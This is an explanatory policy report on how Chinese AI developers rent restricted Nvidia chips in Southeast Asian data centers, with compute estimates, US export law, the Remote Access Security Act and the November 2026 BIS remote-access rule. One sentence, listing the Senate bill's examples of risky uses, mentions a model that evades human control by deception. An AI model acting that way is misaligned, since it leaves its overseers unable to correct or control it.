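Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, which supplied them in 32 racks of 72 chips each. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought the racks from Aivres for about $100 million, but only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* dates the sale to mid-2024. Indosat rented the computing power to INF Tech.

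Indosat, a company in Jakarta, operated the Nvidia chips, and INF Tech used them remotely, so PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* is misleading when it describes them as having made their way to China. Lawyers considered this arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. It would have been diversion if Indosat had shipped the racks to Shanghai.

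Aivres is probably the most sensitive link in the chain. Its parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Aivres could still buy from Nvidia because it is an American company. Some people also worry that blacklisted Chinese companies could rent chips the same way as INF Tech.

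The $100 million was the price of the hardware, not the rent. It comes to about $43,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack. To earn that back in three years of constant use, Indosat would have to charge about $1.65 per chip-hour, before paying for power, space or staff. The H100, a slower chip, rented for between $1.70 and $2.35 on one-year contracts from October 2025 to March 2026, so the deal could well be profitable if the chips stayed in use. Over the same three years, the hardware costs about $91,000 a day whether or not anyone uses it, which may explain why Indosat waited for a customer before buying.

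INF Tech's cluster is small compared with those of the leading laboratories. If each chip is about twice as fast as an H100 and runs at 40 percent of full speed, the cluster would need about 21 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. It is still roughly six times the size at which BIS began requiring a license in November 2026.

The companies that handled the racks after Nvidia all seem to have known who the user was. Aivres had found the customer, INF Tech, and Indosat was renting to it, so neither company would have learned anything new from an identity check. A reporting requirement might have alerted the US government to the deal sooner, but officials would still have needed a rule or a license condition to stop it.

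### ByteDance, DayOne and Aolani

ByteDance appears to rent on a much larger scale, mostly in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne, a Singapore-based data center company, runs the two largest sites there linked to Chinese tenants. Its biggest customer is described as "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform" in a passage quoted by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. ChinaTalk and Reuters both infer that this is ByteDance.

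DayOne is a data center company, so the chips in its buildings may belong to someone else. Before November 2026, a Chinese company needed a US license to install its own advanced chips abroad but not to rent someone else's, so it mattered legally who owned the chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

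A cloud provider from a third country could buy the chips instead and rent them to ByteDance. Aolani Cloud, also based in Singapore, planned to do this with borrowed money. After the November rule, its bankers began to reconsider the loans, a person told The Wall Street Journal in a story carried by Hindustan Times. An Aolani spokesman said the company was working to remain compliant. These reports about Aolani and DayOne concern renting chips, not moving them to China.

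Whether ByteDance can lawfully use a server can thus depend on who bought it, even though ByteDance could train the same model on it either way. A rule about ownership mainly affects who profits from the server. It also leaves an intermediary that regulators can order to stop renting to ByteDance.

### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot, the Chinese start-up that released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, has been accused of training partly on restricted US chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

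Even if Moonshot used servers in Thailand, that would not show that anyone broke US law. Renting them was lawful if the owner had obtained them lawfully and kept them there. The arrangement could have broken US law if the owner had lied to the exporter about who was buying the chips, or if Moonshot had secretly owned them.

Some independent evidence suggests that Moonshot used chips it could not buy. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese laboratories can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them. DePue's analysis is therefore about as consistent with a lawful rental in Thailand as with a smuggled cluster in China.

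### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that built data centers in Southeast Asia and has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that it had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of the chips to go to China. If so, this was diversion, which was illegal long before the November rule. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. By mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department had not put the company on the Entity List, which critics blamed on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

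At one point Megaspeed was due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, another large operator. That would power about 33,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the price Indosat paid, $7.5 billion would buy more than 170,000 chips, about five times as many. The gap doesn't prove anything, since Megaspeed had other sites and probably bought several types of chip. But investigators with full records can make the same comparison, and a company that has bought far more chips than it can power needs to explain where the rest are.

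Other evidence suggests that diversion was common. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of compute into China by the end of 2025. It based the low end on indictments and news investigations. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips after the US threatened to restrict shipments to the country. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. The permits made it harder to move chips out of Malaysia, but Chinese companies could still rent chips that stayed there.

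### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Analysts measure a country's compute in H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's and add up the results. The total leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is for training.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that chips rented abroad would make up 23 percent of China's AI compute in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027 (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). IFP counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the amounts, which produce nearly the same shares and imply that rentals would supply more than 40 percent of the growth in China's compute in 2027. IFP made the forecast before BIS issued its November rule.

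ChinaTalk's estimate for November 2026 was about a fifth of China's compute. It put the share of compute that China could use to train the most advanced models at a third.

| Estimate | Rented compute, in H100-equivalents | Total it is compared with | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | about 1 million (implied) | 2.8 million | more than a third |
| IFP, end of 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 23% |
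| ChinaTalk, November 2026, all compute | about 1.2 million | about 6 million (implied) | about a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, usable for frontier training | about 1.2 million | about 3.6 million (implied) | a third |
| IFP, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

IFP and ChinaTalk roughly agree on how much compute Chinese companies were renting in late 2026, but they differ more on how much China had in total. ChinaTalk's rented share is higher for frontier training because it counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips when modeling the effects of the November rule, and rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. IFP's 32 percent looks similar but is a forecast for all compute a year later.

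ChinaTalk lowered its estimate from more than a third in April to a fifth in November because it built a new estimation model, not because Chinese companies rented less. By its count, based on Epoch AI's data, sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

The rented total of 1.2 million is about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If all those chips could work on one training run at 40 percent of full speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in two and a half days. No developer could do this because the chips are spread over several sites, but the largest sites could each support a run of 10²⁶ operations. SemiAnalysis had expected Chinese hyperscalers to double their leasing abroad to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, while the United States was due to have 56 gigawatts of data center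 capacity by the end of 2026.

### Checking the total from the other side

The April figure of 2.8 million came from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which added up the chips that China had bought, smuggled or made and those it could use remotely. ChinaTalk trusted the result only to within a factor of about ten, mainly because nobody knew how much compute Chinese companies used remotely and because smugglers hide what they do.

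A second article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, tried to check the total by estimating how much work the chips had to do. It estimated that chatbots, business software, surveillance and other uses of finished models required 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock, or about 431,000 if each chip is busy 55 percent of the time. It added 128,000 for training, based on the chip-hours DeepSeek had disclosed for one model, which it raised by half because Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate them. It then divided the sum by 20 percent to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or between jobs, and arrived at 2.8 million.

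The match is only partly reassuring because the answer depends heavily on the percentage used in the last step. Using 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million. The method also seems to count idle chips twice. The article defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips that are in use, but the 431,000 already includes idle ones. Dividing only the busy chips by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million.

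Rentals could also be larger than IFP thought. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026), King wrote that even a modest share of US cloud compute could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI compute. IFP's figures for the end of 2026 imply that rentals would add only about 28 percent (1 million H100-equivalents on top of 3.6 million others). But King was describing what is possible, not counting actual rentals.

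### Why nobody outside the providers has a count

Counting rented compute accurately requires knowing who uses each chip, but cloud providers rarely publish their customers' names. Outsiders have to estimate it from evidence such as buildings, power connections, chip sales and company accounts.

Epoch AI tracks large data centers, and ChinaTalk judged which of them probably had Chinese tenants. About 94 percent of the overseas compute it found this way was at three sites in Johor, two belonging to DayOne and one to Bridge. Most of the rest was at an Oracle site on Batam. But Garcia Herrero reports that only two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. The most likely explanation is that ChinaTalk found a few huge sites with well-known tenants and missed smaller or better-hidden rentals elsewhere. ByteDance, for example, has a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway.

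Garcia Herrero estimated that 32 percent of the data center capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had Chinese owners or tenants. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. Neither figure directly shows the Chinese share of AI chips, because data centers also hold ordinary servers.

No single provider could produce a total either, since each knows only its own customers. ChinaTalk's April article concluded that the US government needed know-your-customer checks, if only to find out how much compute Chinese companies were using. This is a good reason to keep records, whether or not one wants to forbid the rentals. Without records, officials cannot tell whether a restriction has cut Chinese use or only moved it to another provider.

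### The data center boom and who depends on it

Chinese demand helped pay for a boom in data center construction. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in January 2025 on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, some of it through Oracle. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45 percent of capacity in Malaysia and in Thailand now has links to China.

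The host countries gained construction work, rent for local landlords and interest for local banks. Data centers in Southeast Asia have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared among several banks) since 2023, and the region's own banks are the largest known lenders, with 31 percent. Local companies such as Indosat also found customers for equipment they might not otherwise have bought.

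Much of the profit probably goes abroad, though. American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators, and others have links to China. The chips, the most expensive part of an AI data center, are imported.

The operators depend on very few customers. DayOne earned 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its largest customer and 84.3 percent from its two largest, according to Reuters figures reported in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026). By comparison, OpenAI accounts for at most 45 percent of Oracle's backlog. DayOne and Bridge have a combined 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and Garcia Herrero traces both companies' Chinese ties mainly to ByteDance.

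An operator that would struggle to survive without its main customer has little reason to ask that customer difficult questions. Data center developers in the region often sign a long lease with one large tenant and then borrow against the expected rent. In October 2026, DayOne raised about $3.67 billion more to expand in Johor, which it would still owe if ByteDance left.

Chinese lenders share some of that risk. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64 percent, of a loan to ByteDance that is reportedly for data centers in Southeast Asia. Operators with a wider range of tenants, including American technology companies, are safer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the region had more computing capacity than customers after the November rule. Compute had been scarce nearly everywhere that spring, however.

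## US export law before November 2026 and the Remote Access Security Act

US export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict their export, reexport (shipment from one foreign country to another) and transfer within a foreign country. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. When a developer in Shanghai rents a server in Jakarta, the chip stays in Jakarta and only the developer's data and results cross the border.

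### Why renting a chip was not an export

BIS set out its view of cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises. In 2009 it advised that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter when a customer uses that capacity to produce data and sends the data abroad. In 2011 it concluded that the provider therefore needed no export licenses for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it added that letting customers use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, as long as they do not download it.

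These opinions dealt with particular facts, and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules, but the cloud industry relied on them. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had based their compliance systems on the assumption that supplying computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

Some uses of a remote computer did fall under the law, because remote access to controlled technology can count as an export (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). If the server in Jakarta held confidential plans for an American chip and an engineer in Shanghai opened the file, the technology would have gone to China. A developer that trains a model on its own data normally receives no controlled technology.

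Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, distinguishes rentals abroad from rentals inside the United States. For chips abroad, BIS could attach conditions to an export license, such as a ban on renting to Chinese companies, but it had not generally done so, and a Malaysian or Indonesian company usually needed no license to buy advanced chips. BIS had even less authority over chips in the United States, because a sale to a data center in Virginia is not an export, even if the buyer is the subsidiary of a foreign company.

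### From the 2023 chip rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could still buy them for a subsidiary in another country. In October 2023 BIS issued a rule requiring a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran), wherever the company itself was. The rule did not cover renting the chips through a cloud provider.

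The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted foreign cloud capacity much more, by requiring a license to export advanced chips worldwide. The United States and 18 close allies were largely exempt. For most other countries, the rule would have capped total exports to companies without special authorization at 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

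Large cloud providers could have applied for authorization to build beyond the cap. With this authorization, an American provider would still have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, at least three-quarters in the United States and the allied countries together, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. The sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants, which added about 700,000 H100-equivalents in ten months of 2026, could hardly have grown that fast under these limits.

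In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and would replace it. No replacement had appeared by June 2026, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The GAO cannot make BIS enforce the original rule, so the finding mostly added to the confusion.

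Along with the announcement, BIS published guidance warning that training AI models for customers from China and similar countries could require a license under the "catch-all" controls, which apply to otherwise unrestricted deals that support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (described briefly in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Whether a license was needed depended on what the supplier knew about the model's use, so a provider that rented chips to INF Tech for finance and health care would probably have had no reason to apply.

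### Screening remote users inside China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the controls on chip sales to China and, in the same rule, asked about remote users. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) said that BIS would review applications to export chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below a set limit. The H200, with a TPP of about 16,000, qualified for case-by-case review, but the much faster B300 did not.

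To get this treatment, an exporter had to describe how the Chinese buyer would check its customers and keep military users and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely. The exporter also had to list every intended IaaS customer that was in, or had its headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. If the buyer rented out the chips, the exporter had to verify that no one would pass on a model trained on them to users not named in the license without BIS's approval.

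BIS asked for customer lists for chips inside China, where it would have the most trouble checking them. A Malaysian provider could rent out faster Blackwell chips to the same customers without giving BIS a list. The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted H200s outside China, so ByteDance had a better chance of getting a license to use H200s in a data center in China than in one in Malaysia.

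The screening has barely been tested in practice, if at all. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers but none had shipped, and that Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments.

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it was still enforcing the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies abroad. Suppliers had asked because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations. The guidance also said that "bona fide" data center operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice, but it did not define the term, as Rosenbaum and Levitt noted. It confirmed who needed a license to obtain chips and did not change the rules for rentals.

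### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced a narrower bill, S. 3519, in December 2025.

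The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" to an item under US jurisdiction. The definition applies only when a foreign person uses the item over a network from another location and the Commerce Secretary has determined that its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The bill's state-of-mind terms cover different degrees of fault. A reckless person ignores a known risk, and a negligent person misses a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Read literally, the terms describe the foreign user, which is odd because people rarely log in to a rented cluster through carelessness. They make more sense for a provider that failed to ask who was behind a shell company, and BIS would probably have to clarify in its regulations whose state of mind matters. The bill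 doesn't change the standard for criminal guilt, so negligence would matter mainly for civil penalties.

The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), leaves out the state-of-mind words and has a stricter risk test. The Secretary would have to determine that use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk". The bill's examples include training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automates cyberattacks or evades human control by deception. A company could argue that use of a newly released chip has not yet demonstrated such a risk, whereas the House test would let the Secretary act on a forecast.

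| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and companies with a parent there |
| Services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
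| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| State of mind | At least negligent | Not in the definition |
| Risk | "could pose a serious risk" | "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

Neither text bans any rental. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which chips, customers and uses need a license, and those rules could cover far less than the law would allow. The House text requires the Commerce Department to keep two congressional committees informed, but not to get their approval.

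Some of the bill's supporters seem to have had the narrower text in mind. During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That phrase comes from the Senate bill, while the text the House was about to pass would also let BIS regulate customers in other countries, such as France.

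The IAPS brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that a developer could avoid the Senate bill by training on a managed platform, where the provider runs the underlying software and the customer supplies the data and instructions. The research institute recommends covering such platforms too. It also thinks the House text reaches finished software used over the internet, which could give BIS authority over foreigners' use of American AI models, including chatbots.

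### Data centers inside the United States

Both texts cover chips in American data centers, because neither limits where the chip has to be and US export jurisdiction covers every item in the country unless the regulations exclude it. The bill's 2024 predecessor made this explicit by covering items "without regard to the physical location". *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, gives the example of a Chinese company renting a cluster overseas, but the bill would also let BIS require a license if that company rented in Virginia.

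The House and Senate texts differ when both the user and the server are in the United States. A Chinese citizen on a visa in Seattle who used a server in Virginia could fall under the House definition but not the Senate one, which requires a connection from abroad. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary with staff in California might fall under neither. The House text covers foreign persons, and export law generally treats a company organized in the United States as American. Under the Senate bill, the subsidiary's Chinese parent would count, but the staff would be connecting from inside the country.

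### The bill's position in December 2026

The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November, but by early December its central idea was close to becoming law through another bill. Senator Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act mainly restricts chip sales to China. Banks had it added to the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act now also contains provisions, backed by McCormick, to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers.

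Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to include the act in the final defense bill, people familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. But both houses still have to vote, and congressional leaders had not yet released the text. The reports differ on the act's main ban. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips and on remote access to them, while Eastland describes a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. It is unclear whether the remote-access provisions cover data centers in the United States.

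The Remote Access Security Act affected the market even without passing. Nvidia said in July that the Act could have "a material impact on our business", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*. Nvidia also warned buyers about legal risks and told them it would not sell to anyone who rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, CNBC reported, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. That limit would exclude a provider set up mainly to serve ByteDance, but one that rented 49 percent of its GPUs to Chinese companies could still buy from Nvidia.

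### The case for restricting rentals

Representative Bill Huizenga gave the supporters' main argument in the House debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." This is hard to dispute for training, since a model trained on rented chips is no worse than one trained on owned chips. But Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site, so controls on sales do some good even if rentals stay unrestricted.

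Some individual rentals are clearly large enough to matter, despite the common reply that they are too small. Tan cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider. If each is about twice as fast as an H100 and runs at 40 percent of full speed, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. INF Tech's 2,300 chips, by contrast, are far fewer than a leading developer would need to train a new model.

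Supporters also think rentals weaken the US position in negotiations with China. The Trump administration secured continued supplies of Chinese rare earths partly by suspending newly expanded export controls. Permission to buy a chip is worth less to China if its companies can rent a better one. Some supporters also want to protect American AI companies, whose Chinese competitors can use rented American chips to catch up.

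Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, supported the bill but blamed Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement, which in his view left no clear safeguards against remote use.

### The case for leaving access open

Opponents argue that a Chinese developer on an American cloud is easier to watch than one with its own chips in China. In 2023, Egan and Heim gave a similar reason for opposing a complete ban. US intelligence agencies can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, but how much they learn this way is not public. The providers have the technical ability to monitor what their customers run, though they generally say they don't.

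This is a good argument for keeping American clouds open to Chinese customers, but a much weaker one for leaving data centers in Southeast Asia unrestricted, because a Singaporean provider renting out servers in Malaysia gives US agencies far less access. Tan favors closing both routes at once, because restricting only foreign data centers would push Chinese customers toward American ones, though anyone who values the intelligence would consider that shift an advantage.

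Opponents argue that the United States would lose leverage by cutting off rented compute, because it could no longer threaten to do so, and that China would have one more reason to make its own chips. This is a reason to delay regulations, but it is a weak objection to the Remote Access Security Act, which only gives BIS the authority to issue them. The threat is also more convincing if the government clearly has the power to carry it out.

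Nvidia says broad access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology. If providers must vet every user, some data centers may find it easier to buy Chinese chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the chip bills in the defense package to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. The article adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

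The satellite case is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence about rentals. They cover sales inside China, where the US already restricts Nvidia's chips and the Chinese government pushes companies to buy domestic ones, so they do not show that a data center in Johor would switch to Chinese chips. Tan reports that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of chips to export, so few foreign data centers could switch soon, though this limit will ease as Chinese production grows.

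China could also retaliate. In 2025, it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs and the extension of US export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China still makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs. Southeast Asian governments would object to Washington deciding who may use computers on their territory, and they would lose revenue.

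The most practical objection may be that controls on remote access would be hard to enforce. GAO reviews found BIS already stretched by the controls on physical chips, so cloud providers would have to do most of the checking. Customers can hide behind shell companies, disguise their location or split a training run among several data centers. Tan suggests starting with strict checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and requiring BIS review only for clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. Ordinary customers, such as a foreign company that streams films from an American cloud, would then have to do little to comply.

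## The US remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access without waiting for Congress to pass a law. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more than a modest amount of compute. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, although the public can comment until January 19, 2027. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

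### When a seller needs a license

The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. Under it, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, needs a license if they know that the chips are going to a foreign data center that gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Hong Kong counts as part of China. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS will decide applications case by case, and there are no general exceptions that allow particular kinds of shipment without a license.

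The rule attaches its conditions to the chip, because BIS has no general power over a Singaporean company that sells computing time in Malaysia. The US claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that depend on American technology wherever they are, including those TSMC made in Taiwan. Foreign products with only a little American content are normally exempt from US export rules. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the seller of a foreign server containing these chips cannot rely on that exemption if it knows of the prohibited use.

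The license requirement covers compute supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so using an intermediary does not avoid it. If a Thai company rents a cluster and trains a model for a Chinese developer, the cluster counts. According to BIS's introduction to the rule, it also counts if the Thai company only provides AI models to a Chinese company. That could cover much ordinary business, such as a chatbot service with a large customer in Shanghai. Heim and colleagues left such services out of their proposal.

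The rule applies based on where a company is headquartered, not on nationality. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide to the rule by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, points out that a company is not covered merely because it has Chinese employees, a Chinese founder or a Chinese minority shareholder. A start-up founded in Singapore by Chinese engineers can therefore still rent as many chips as it likes, as long as it is really based there and is not working for a company in China.

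### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the number for several chips:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

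Five racks of B200s or four racks of B300s, at 72 chips per rack, are enough to exceed the threshold. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta had 32 racks of that size. Arcee's 2,048 B300s would have been about nine times the threshold.

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the speed. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. If the chips run at 40 percent of that speed, they perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The same cluster would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Both times would be half as long with 8-bit arithmetic.

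The conversion is different for some newer chips. BIS rates a chip by whichever number format gives the highest TPP, which for the B300 is a 4-bit format (13,500 trillion operations per second × 4 bits). At 16 bits, the B300 is only about as fast as the B200. A group of 223 B300s performs about 5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second, a third less than 758 H100s, and would take about 580 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that trains at 16 bits therefore reaches the threshold with less computing power if it rents the newest chips.

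A Chinese company can do useful work below the threshold, but it cannot train a leading model in a reasonable time. At ordinary efficiency, 758 H100s could do as much computation in about seven weeks as Trinity Large's pre-training used. Renting such a cluster for 90 days would cost about $7 million at Nebius' list price.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, not how much it uses in total. A Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s for five days would perform fewer operations than one that kept 750 for three months, but only the first rental would need a license. The limit is simple to check because the provider only has to know how many chips the customer can use. With a threshold in FLOP, the provider would have to add up chip-hours and guess how efficiently the customer used them.

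BIS set a much lower threshold than most earlier proposals. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice as much. Tan had suggested reviewing only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. BIS also wanted to control the running of advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them, so a limit of several hundred chips makes more sense for that purpose than for training. ChinaTalk notes that the threshold is low enough to catch large deployments of finished models.

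### Linked data centers

BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two linked sites. Data centers are linked if a physical or digital network connects them so that they can share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. According to AnJie Broad, two data centers are not linked just because they belong to the same group of companies.

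This may let a customer avoid the license requirement by using several unrelated providers. If a Chinese developer rented 750 H100s from each of five companies whose systems were not connected, it would have 3,750 chips, and it is not clear that any of the five would need a license. The developer would struggle to use them all for one training run, but it could run experiments on one cluster and serve users from another.

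It is also unclear which customers' compute an operator has to add together. Suppose a data center in Johor has ten unrelated Chinese customers, each with 100 H100s. Each customer is well below the threshold, but their total exceeds it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found no clear answer in the rule, and AnJie Broad thinks it depends on the facts. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends keeping a total for each customer group. A cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the chips that serve such customers separate from the rest.

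### Chips that are already installed

BIS treats a change of use as a new transfer, so its license requirement can cover chips that a data center already has, which a rule on shipments would normally miss. If a data center in Malaysia buys 5,000 chips for European customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba, the owner or operator needs a license first, even though the chips never move. This applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even if they had no part in importing them. Anyone who ships chips without a license must tell the recipient about this obligation.

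Data centers that served large Chinese customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough. BIS has become much slower at processing licenses in recent years, according to ChinaTalk, so some operators could do everything asked of them and still have to choose between cutting off a customer and taking a legal risk.

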